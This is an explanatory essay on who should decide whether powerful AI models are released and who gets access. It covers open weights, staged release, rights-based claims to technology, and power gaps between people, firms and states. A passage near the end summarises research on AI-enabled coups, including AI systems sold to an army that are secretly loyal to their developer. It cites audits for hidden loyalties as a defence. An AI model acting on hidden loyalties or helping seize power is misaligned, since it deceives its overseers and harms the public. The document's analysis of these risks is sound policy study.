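# Who should decide whether powerful AI is released, and who should have access to it?

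## What does it mean to release an AI model, or to democratise AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns its task from examples. A developer, usually a company, trains the program on a very large amount of text, images or other data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights or parameters, until its answers become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or train it further to behave in ways the developer never intended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. So only a few organisations can build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, but a very large number of people could use one if its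 developer let them.

To release a model is to make it available outside the organisation that built it, to anyone from a few partners to the whole world. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component is free to download. These levels give more detail than the choice between "open" and "closed" AI that people often argue about. One of the six, staged release, is more of a timetable than a level, because the developer widens access in steps and watches for harm between them. Four positions on the gradient matter most for who holds power over a model.

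| Option | Who can use the model | Who can alter it | Who can watch its use | Can the developer reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Yes; the model has not left the building |
| Vetted access | Organisations or people whom the developer approves | The developer, and sometimes users within set limits | The developer | Yes, by ending access |
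| Hosted access for all | Anyone who signs up | The developer, and sometimes users within set limits | The developer | Yes, by ending access |
| Open weights | Anyone with the computers to run it | Anyone with the computers and the skill | Nobody, when people run it on their own machines | No |

### Models that stay on the developer's computers

A developer's staff canes use a model that has not been released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model and may not know that it exists. The model stays within the company only as long as the company's security holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting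 that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The same technical setup is used for vetted access and for hosted access open to all. The model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through a chat window or connect other software through an application programming interface (API). Because each request passes through the developer's computers, the developer can log it, refuse it or close the user's account. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for regulators to administer access in tiers, says its purpose is to let the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

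Hosting also lets a developer add safeguards, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and keep them in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one design, in which a less capable model answered when users asked Claude Fable 5 about certain risky topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless questions. A developer can therefore place one model at two points on the gradient at once. In November 2026, Anthropic offered the same underlying model to all users with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and, under the name Mythos, to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

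Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on the customer's own examples. The customer gets an altered model, but the training runs on the developer's machines and the developer sets the terms.

Because the model stays with the developer, users can also lose access to it. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that earlier Fable and Mythos models went offline after government directives. Withdrawing a model can stop ongoing harm, but it cannot undo what users did while they had access. The possibility of withdrawal also makes everyone who built their work on the model dependent on the developer and on whoever can give the developer orders. A copy on a user's own computer, by contrast, stays available in the same version for as long as the user wants it.

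Vetting users works much less well when they receive a model's weights. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others case by case. A week later somebody leaked them, and anyone could download them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) calls this sequence predictable. A vetted user of a hosted model can misuse it or share a password, but has no weights to pass on.

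### Open weights

Anyone can download, run, alter and share the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict use. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that come with everything needed to rebuild them, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2. The weights matter most for questions of control, since they are enough to run and modify the model.

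Publishing weights is the only release option that a developer cannot reverse. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private computers and other sites. The developer also cannot repair those copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that a person exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. The company that runs a hosted model can fix it for all users at once.

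A developer that holds back a model this year can correct a mistake by publishing it next year, but it cannot undo the decision to publish. This does not prove that holding back is right, because delay also harms the people who go without the model.

Even when a model's weights are published, not everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether a component is available at all, from access, whether a given person can do anything with it. It puts the price of the eight specialised chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, at a minimum of $256,000, not including servers. Renting is cheaper, and smaller versions of some models run on a personal computer. But the newest open-weight models are even larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8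 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A village school could lawfully download them but would have no hardware to run them on, while a well-funded criminal group could run them without anyone monitoring what it did.

### GPT-2, a staged release

The best-known early attempt to move along the gradient slowly was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, which began in February 2019. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, which enabled it to write passable paragraphs. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a much smaller one.

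Over the next nine months it published the rest in steps. The first version had 124 million parameters, by OpenAI's later count, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. Selected partners received the larger versions early to study them. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers found the text credible, and in one group 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on extremist positions and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said that readers found the largest version only slightly more credible than the previous one (6.91 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.72) and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

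AI researchers had disagreed about the delay from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that August that some thought it a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The quiet nine months do not settle the dispute, because the delay may have helped, the model may never have been very dangerous, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. The delay also depended on other groups' restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had yet published a full-size version. Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also chosen to withhold their own large models.

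Each step of OpenAI's staged release put another set of weights on the internet permanently, so OpenAI had time to think before each step but could not reverse it afterwards. A developer that hosts its model can also reverse a step after taking it.

GPT-2 was tiny by the standards of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters, and the ones it uses at any moment number about 70 times GPT-2's total. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but GPT-2 was also much less capable. It needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes described fires burning under water. Anthropic reports that its new model, in testing before its release in 2026, took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The worries in 2019 were about fake text, and a developer that made the wrong choice about release then would have been responsible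 for less harm.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that widen access to their models often say they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues say the phrase covers four different aims.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, a working internet connection. Democratising development means letting more people take part in building and adapting models. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world, coordinated by Hugging Face with French government money, spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that AI companies earn. A government could do that through taxes. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would bind themselves in advance to give away a meaningful part of their profits in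 any year when those profits exceed, for instance, 1% of the world's economic output.

The fourth aim, democratising governance, is to spread influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared, so that the people affected have some part in making them.

Wider use of an AI tool does not always bring more benefit. Seger and colleagues give the example of a tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from operating it, and someone could use it to find new poisons. If a few approved researchers used it and the resulting medicines reached everyone who needed them, the public would get most of the benefit without using the tool.

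The aims can also conflict, as Moonshot's releases show. The company published the weights of Kimi K3, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, with the stated purpose of "making frontier intelligence openly available" (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model). That widened use, and it widened development even more, since anyone with the means may now study the model and build on it. But Moonshot made the decision to publish, and people in other countries who may benefit from the model, or suffer from what somebody does with it, had no vote. They cannot reverse the decision by voting later either, because published weights cannot be recalled.

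Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer dictate what others do with the model, but this doesn't settle who should decide whether to publish them. Defenders of open weights stress the loss of control. Emad Mostaque made that case when he was chief executive of Stability AI, which published the image generator Stable Diffusion, warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Yet Stability AI was itself an unelected entity when it decided to publish. So was OpenAI when it withheld a model for most of 2019, having talked to many people and then decided for itself.

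Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three aims. They reason that wide access can do harm as well as good, so AI should be spread only where doing so fits the interests and values of the people it affects. A fair democratic process is the way to find out where that is. If the process leads to limits on access, as it has for certain medicines, then those limits, rather than unrestricted release, are the democratic outcome. Such a process gives a decision legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

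If there is a weak point, it is the step from values to votes. If people have a claim to knowledge and technology that does not depend on what their neighbours prefer, a majority that shut them out would wrong them, however fair the procedure. Seger and colleagues leave some room for this by counting constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, but whether those protections should cover access to powerful AI is open to debate.

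Whenever a developer finishes a powerful model, two questions therefore arise: who should have access to it, and who should decide that. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other, since a company acting alone might happen to choose well and an electorate might choose badly.

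## Do all people have a claim to knowledge and technology?

People who say that everyone should have access to powerful AI may mean any of four things. The first is published knowledge, such as the research behind a model and the results of its safety tests. The second is use of the model through a website or an app. The third is possession of the model's weights. The fourth is a share of the benefits, such as cheaper medicine or a payment from a company's profits, which can reach people who never use a model.

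People can easily prove one of these claims and then assume they have proved another. Most of the usual arguments for universal access support a claim to published knowledge, a service or a share of the benefits, but not to a model's weights. The arguments from liberty and from the low cost of copying also support access to the weights, but they weaken as a model becomes more dangerous to people other than its user.

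### The human right to science

The United Nations (UN) adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Under Article 27, everyone has a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The same article also protects authors' interests in their own scientific work. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right to science binding on the states that joined. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

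The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, gave the fullest official interpretation of Article 15 in *General comment No. 25* (2020). *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, points out that the comment is not binding, so its influence depends on its legitimacy.

The Committee counts knowledge itself among the benefits of science, along with products such as vaccines. It wants states to open the research findings and data that they pay for to the public. It also wants everyone to have equal access to the applications of science, particularly where people need them to enjoy another right, such as the right to health. It holds that people have a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction. It bases this partly on the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Universal Declaration,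 which use words for "participate" where the English text has "share".

This reading gives people a good claim to published knowledge and useful services, but a claim to weights only in special cases. People might have a claim to the weights of BLOOM, the language model that volunteers built with French government money, if weights count as publicly funded findings or data. That rule doesn't cover a model that a company paid for itself. The Committee says scientists have a right in principle to publish their results. This protects developers who want to publish, but it doesn't entitle anyone to force a developer to publish.

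Governments may limit the right to science, but only by law, for the general welfare, and with the least restrictive measure that would work. If safeguards on a hosted model would prevent the harm, a government could not justify shutting the model down. The Committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments act to avert unacceptable harm before the science is certain. Harm is unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. Where people disagree about a risky technology, the Committee wants the public to learn about the risks and to decide, through open deliberation, whether to accept them.

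Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, find that human rights are a strong but incomplete basis for claiming access to technology. People have the most urgent claim to a technology when it is the only or best feasible way to secure a right, and most uses of AI may not yet meet that test. The claim also ends once people have what they need for a decent life. People's claim to AI could grow stronger as they come to rely on it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and asks whether some models will become so basic that denying people access to them violates human rights.

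### Knowledge that sharing does not use up

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for delivering babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations and hid it under drapes while they worked. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were standard practice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast this with the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented at Volvo in 1959. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free, and the belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

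Economists call knowledge non-rival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The argument for access adds the moral premise that people who can do a great deal of good with little sacrifice ought to do it. If the Chamberlens had told other surgeons about their forceps, they would have saved mothers and children and lost only their advantage over competitors.

That advantage does matter, because inventors who expect to lose it immediately may not invent. The UN Committee accepts that patents encourage research for this reason, but adds that high prices can put essential medicines out of poor people's reach.

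Model weights are also non-rival, and copying them costs almost nothing. But running the model uses chips and electricity that cannot serve someone else at the same time. The argument from non-rivalry therefore supports free weights more directly than it supports a free service, which somebody has to pay for.

The phrase "at little cost" is a problem because publishing a model may do great harm to third parties, even though the extra copy costs the publisher nothing. A seat belt is harmless in anyone's hands, but a model may help some users hurt others. Instructions for making a poison are as non-rival as instructions for making a vaccine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that knowledge with both good and dangerous uses may need restriction, and suggest delivering its benefits through tools or services instead.

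The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, but a woman who could hire them benefited from the instrument without seeing it. One family could attend only so many births, though, and nobody else could offer the same help. A company can serve an AI model to millions of people at once, so keeping the weights secret probably harms the public less than the Chamberlens' secret did. But people the company does not reach still get no benefit from the model, just as women who could not hire a Chamberlen got none from the forceps.

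### Freedom to use a tool without permission

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the liberty argument bluntly in an October 2026 interview with Politico's newsletter Decoded. He said OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and "people having the agency", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026). He rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that a single company should hold it and hand out the benefits. He would not accept that arrangement even if it guaranteed no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he thinks people will do vastly more good than bad with AI.

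Altman combined two arguments. His remark about agency rests on the idea that adults may choose their own tools, and that anyone who wants to stop them must give a reason. Someone who wants to write a novel with AI does not owe an official an explanation. His remark about good and bad uses is a forecast. The agency argument can hold even if the forecast is wrong in some cases, because free societies let adults do many things that bring no net benefit.

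But people's freedom to take risks with their own lives is easier to defend than a freedom to impose risks on others. A man who loses his savings to an AI-assisted scam never agreed to that risk, and he gains nothing when a stranger uses the same model to learn chemistry. Adding up a model's good and bad uses hides the fact that the benefits and harms can fall on different people. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make the choice for other people. The UN Committee's reading of the right to science would also leave the decision to accept such risks to the public.

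Altman does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI, according to Sunil (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the rival whose position he was criticising, replied that its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. Both companies seem to accept that individual choice is enough to settle the matter for ordinary AI tools but not for the worst dangers. They disagree about where to draw the line, and a general appeal to agency doesn't help much with that.

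Taken to its conclusion, the liberty argument supports open weights, because only people with their own copy of a model can use it without a provider's permission. Yet OpenAI runs its leading models as hosted services, and Sunil reports that Altman told Vanity Fair that rivals' open-source models would bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". The liberty argument also does nothing for people who cannot afford a subscription, because it is a claim to be left alone.

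### What developers owe to the people who helped

Companies trained their language models on text that millions of people wrote, and they built on decades of taxpayer-funded research. According to the fairness argument, those who profit from a joint effort owe something to the others who took part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count many kinds of people as contributors, including teachers, people who mine minerals for electronics, and those who keep power and transport running. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) makes a similar case based on AI's use of publicly funded research and cultural data, but warns that unlimited use of AI could drain energy that future generations need.

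The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people who merely receive a public good must pay for it. For example, someone who enjoys overhearing a neighbour's music does not owe the neighbour money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers did more than receive public knowledge, because they used it on an industrial scale to make a product. A developer can also object that it already pays through wages, taxes and the price of its supplies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is unclear whether these payments reach all the contributors, or reach them fairly.

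It is harder to justify a claim for someone who made no identifiable contribution, such as a young child or a fisher on a remote island. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. This seems weaker than a debt to known contributors, since it rests on the difficulty of tracing contributions. But they also have a separate argument for people who did not contribute, based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and children do nothing to deserve where they are born. If technology can narrow that gap, the people who control it have some responsibility to use it that way.

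This kind of debt entitles people to benefits from the technology. Taxpayers who paid for a power station can expect electricity from it, but they cannot each claim a turbine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to a material benefit they are actually in a position to enjoy, and they leave open whether it comes as a free service, through the state or as a share of the profits. By their standard, a village school gets nothing from model weights it cannot run, but it might gain a lot from a free tutoring service. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, and the conclusion that services can be enough is convenient for a company that sells them. It is less convenient for the company that the two philosophers, while allowing developers a larger share of the rewards, deny them any right to keep the benefits to themselves.

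### Outside scrutiny

Programmers who publish the code of ordinary software have long relied on strangers to find its mistakes. Advocates of open weights expect strangers to find faults in AI models in the same way. A developer's own staff will miss some faults and may have commercial reasons not to look hard, so outsiders should be able to check the models too.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and AI until then, but they doubted that this would last as models became more capable. Finding a safety flaw in a model takes a lot of time and money, fixing it is often not simple, and attackers meanwhile learn about the same flaws. Seger's group recommended giving researchers and auditors special access to the riskiest models instead of publishing them.

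Finding errors in a model requires capable examiners with deep access to it, but it doesn't require giving everyone a copy. However, the developer usually picks the examiners and can drop one who publishes embarrassing results. Having an independent body pick them would remove much of this problem, though any small group will still miss things that a curious outsider might have found. The wider public still has a claim to read the findings. The UN Committee holds that information about the risks and benefits of technology should be accessible to everyone without discrimination.

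### A right to govern AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that individuals and communities have a right to help govern the AI systems that shape their lives, which is different from a right to access them. They adapt this "Right to AI" from the French theorist Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape a city together instead of leaving it to planners and markets.

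They give four grounds. The first is democratic legitimacy. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI now affects loans, university admissions and the political content people see. The second is social justice, which means that communities whose values the training data misrepresent should help design the systems. The third is epistemic autonomy, or people's ability to form their own views of what is true or valuable. A few companies could weaken this ability if their systems filtered most of what people read. The fourth is that people produce data together, so they should manage it together.

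None of this gives an individual a right to download anything. Open weights could even weaken collective control, because a community cannot enforce its agreed limits on private copies. The argument from epistemic autonomy comes closest to supporting open weights, because published weights make it easier to build more independent models, and autonomy is safer with many of these than with a few. A subscription to an AI service does not satisfy the right either. Mushkani and colleagues put merely using AI services on the lowest of their four tiers of participation, because developers keep nearly all the authority.

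Their argument depends heavily on the premise that AI is infrastructure, like a power grid or a school system. Newspapers and supermarkets also affect people's lives, but few people think readers or shoppers should therefore vote on how they are run. The premise is more convincing for a system that screens most of a country's job applicants than for an app that edits holiday photos.

### Treatments and pathogens

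In medicine, a strong right to benefit exists alongside strict control over possession.

| What a person might claim | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | How a disease spreads; the results of drug trials | Research papers; the results of safety tests |
| Use of a service | Vaccination or treatment | Answers from a hosted model |
| Possession | A live sample of the pathogen | The weights of a model that could help someone cause mass harm |
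| A share of the benefits | Less disease in the community | New medicines, cheaper goods or payments from profits |

A child has a good claim to a measles vaccine because it protects her health. That claim doesn't entitle her parents to keep live measles virus at home, because having the virus would do nothing for her health. Specialised laboratories hold dangerous pathogens under strict rules so that other people can have vaccines and treatments.

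The comparison does not fit every model, because a vaccine and a virus are separate things, whereas the same weights may help a doctor make a diagnosis and help somebody else plan an attack. The right to health can also extend to the means of making a medicine when the recipe is safe to share. When a patent puts an essential drug out of poor people's reach, the UN Committee wants states to use compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make the drug without the patent holder's consent. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people is more like the pathogen, but one that can do little harm resembles the recipe, and the case for publishing its weights is good.

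Whoever decides which kind of model it is can get it wrong. The Committee found that states had classified some drugs as harmful and medically useless on too little evidence. It gave the example of cannabis, which can treat certain epilepsies, and called for regular revision of such classifications. Restrictions on model weights would also need regular revision. Seger and colleagues expected that some models too risky to publish at first could become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

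### When the provider can withdraw the service

Whoever controls a hosted service can withdraw it, as users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models found in 2026. This is a serious objection to treating hosted access as enough, because access that another party can end at any time looks more like a favour than a right.

Long before AI, the Green Revolution of the twentieth century raised harvests with new farming technologies, but it also made farmers more dependent on the companies that supplied those technologies. The UN Committee cites this dependence as one reason the UN General Assembly later recognised peasants' right to determine their own food and agriculture systems. The Committee concludes that the right to science should leave peasants free to choose the technologies that suit them best.

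Once people have downloaded a model's open weights, they no longer depend on the developer to keep using that copy. But somebody who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro still depends on Moonshot for a better version, and on a data centre's owner if they rent the chips.

Governments could also make a service harder to withdraw. The Committee interprets the right to science as requiring states to prevent private companies from interfering with it, and applies a strong presumption against state measures that set the right back. A law could require a provider to give notice and reasons before a shutdown, allow users to appeal, and keep the service running for hospitals. Governments could also use something like a compulsory licence to place a second copy of the weights with another approved host, so that no single company could cut everyone off.

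Such rules would give users some of the security of open weights and still let somebody stop a dangerous use. They would also leave much power with the hosts and the state that regulates them, and a state was responsible for taking Fable and Mythos offline. People who trust neither the hosts nor the state will not think a legal promise of service is as good as having their own copy of the model.

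## How does unequal access create power over others?

Suppose each resident of a town, and one firm there, can do the same amount. A new AI model then doubles what each resident can do but multiplies what the firm can do by ten, because the firm buys a better version and runs more copies. Nobody has lost any ability, but the firm is now five times as capable as each resident.

Whether the residents should mind depends on what they use AI for. Someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or learn Spanish is better off, and the firm's capability of 10 takes nothing from her. But if she is negotiating with the firm, the result depends on their relative capability. Suppose they split the gains from a deal in proportion to capability. Before the model arrived, they were equally capable, so a deal worth $100 gave them $50 each. Now her capability is 2 and the firm's is 10, so she gets a sixth. Even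 if AI makes the deal worth $200, her share falls to about $33, and the deal would have to be worth $300 for her to get $50 again. Real bargaining is less mechanical, but people can clearly become more capable and still end up with less.

One input, computing power, has already grown on this scale. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Computing power is not the same as capability, and users shared in the growth. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve about a billion users and the other half for research and training.

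### Two objections to the gap

A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what parties can do to each other or withhold from each other. Some asymmetries are harmless. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but she needs his consent, and he can complain to a medical board or sue her.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere in your life at will and with impunity. *Republicanism* (2003), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to ancient Rome. Pettit argues that people under a kindly master are still dominated, even if he leaves them alone. This differs from the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Some American colonists made the same complaint about Britain, saying that a government that took only one penny in tax also had the power to take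 their last penny.

A small translation bureau might build its business on one company's AI model. Pettit would call the bureau dominated if it could not switch to another model and had no way to appeal, even if the company had never raised its prices unfairly or cut the bureau off. A sceptic can reply that an unused power matters only as much as the chance that somebody will use it, and that a company that mistreats its customers loses them. This is partly right, but the chance can change with the company's owners or its rivals' fortunes, which the bureau does not control. In the meantime, the bureau's manager may hesitate to criticise the company in public.

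*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI, arguing that AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, partly because the companies behind it can influence elections without proper accountability. The charge is stronger for influence over elections than for a chatbot with several good competitors, because voters cannot avoid that influence by changing their subscription.

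In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objects to relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, exclude or demean others. On this relational view of equality, people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, whether or not they own the same amount. Once everyone has enough to take part in society as an equal, Anderson finds further differences in income much less troubling, though how much less depends on how easily the rich can turn money into status or political influence.

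By Anderson's standard, the firm in the example may use its tenfold capability to design better shoes, but not to drown out the residents whenever the town council asks for opinions. Everyone's agreement to the firm's terms of service would not justify this, because Anderson holds that domination can violate people's freedom even when they entered the relationship by contract.

Neither Pettit nor Anderson asks for equal capability. Pettit wants rules and institutions that stop the stronger party from acting at will, but he warns that a state strong enough to provide them can itself come to dominate people. Anderson also wants the stronger party to listen to the weaker one.

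### Between individuals: better and worse representatives

AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks for a user, put people with unequal access into direct contests with each other. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that people may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Companies tend to charge more for stronger reasoning and faster answers, so Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to be widely available but the most valuable uses to remain unequally shared. A landlord with a thousand agents, for example, could contest every tenant's complaint at once, while each tenant would have only one agent to respond with.

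Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what a better agent is worth in a small market at the company's San Francisco office. Claude models interviewed 69 employees, then bought and sold belongings for them without checking back. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet the participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

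The volunteers all worked for one AI company and had little money at stake, so these prices are a poor guide to negotiations over wages or rents. The more worrying finding is that people with the weaker agent did not notice, because nobody can contest a disadvantage they are unaware of. Instructions to bargain hard also made no statistically significant difference. If that holds elsewhere, people who cannot afford a stronger agent will struggle to make up for it with skill.

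Skill still matters because, as Sharp and colleagues note, managing agents on a complicated task may require a lot of technical confidence, though this need may decline as people learn to give instructions in ordinary language. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend most on their agents, and so to suffer most when the service fails.

Agents could narrow some gaps too. A tenant who could never pay a lawyer may get a competent letter to her landlord from an AI model, and a shopper's agent could spot a deceptive price. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) doubts that unequal agents are clearly worse than existing inequalities, and expects agents to do a great deal to weaken online platforms' power over their users. It also mentions two proposals for protecting people with weak agents. A public body or company could guarantee everyone a basic agent, or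 agents could carry credentials so that they dealt only with others of similar ability. The credentials would be awkward in practice because a tenant cannot refuse to deal with a landlord who has a better agent.

### Between companies and the public

A provider can exercise power over its users without withdrawing the service. It can raise the price, change the model in an update or decide which other software an agent may connect to. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud companies, software platforms and banks as gatekeepers because an agent that cannot reach a user's calendar or bank account can give advice but can do little to act on it.

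Competition limits this power as long as users can switch providers. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found in 2025 that the performance gap between leading models was narrowing, which gives users more alternatives. Switching gets harder once a business has built its records and software around one provider. The best-known AI companies also depend on suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. One of Anthropic's main suppliers, Google, also competes with it.

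AI could also weaken an older limit on power. Rulers need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation a ruler or plotter now needs.

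Unequal access to AI might give some people power over others in several ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could sell an army AI systems that are secretly loyal to the developer's own leaders. A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones.

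This is a forecast, and parts of it are further off than others. An AI model that writes excellent software still cannot make arrests, and replacing soldiers would require a government to deploy large numbers of autonomous weapons without proper controls. But replacing only some of the people a coup requires would still make it easier to attempt and to keep secret, for example if it needed a few hundred willing people instead of thousands.

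A company that keeps its best model internal protects the public from outsiders who would misuse it, but also gives its own leaders the largest possible lead over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend two measures that don't require publishing the weights: sharing access to the most powerful systems among several bodies able to check one another, and having auditors look for hidden loyalties.

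### Between states

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The other 18% or so went to the rest of the world. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

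The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who used Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. Microsoft's 2025 report counted only seven countries with a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Companies, not universities or governments, now make more than 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

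AI use is spread more widely than top models are, though still unevenly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5% of people in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) use AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, and that the gap is growing. But heavy use does not give a country control over AI. In Singapore, 63.4% of people use AI, but the country was not among the seven with a top model.

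A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still build models that are nearly as capable. Microsoft estimated that China was less than six months behind the American frontier in 2025, although China had a small fraction of America's computing power. But even when the models are similar, a country with seven times as many chips can run far more copies, whether to design drugs or to search for weaknesses in another country's software.

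Countries that import chips also depend on decisions made abroad. American export controls long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and in January officials began to review applications case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. American officials decide whether China gets them, and a later government could change the rule again.

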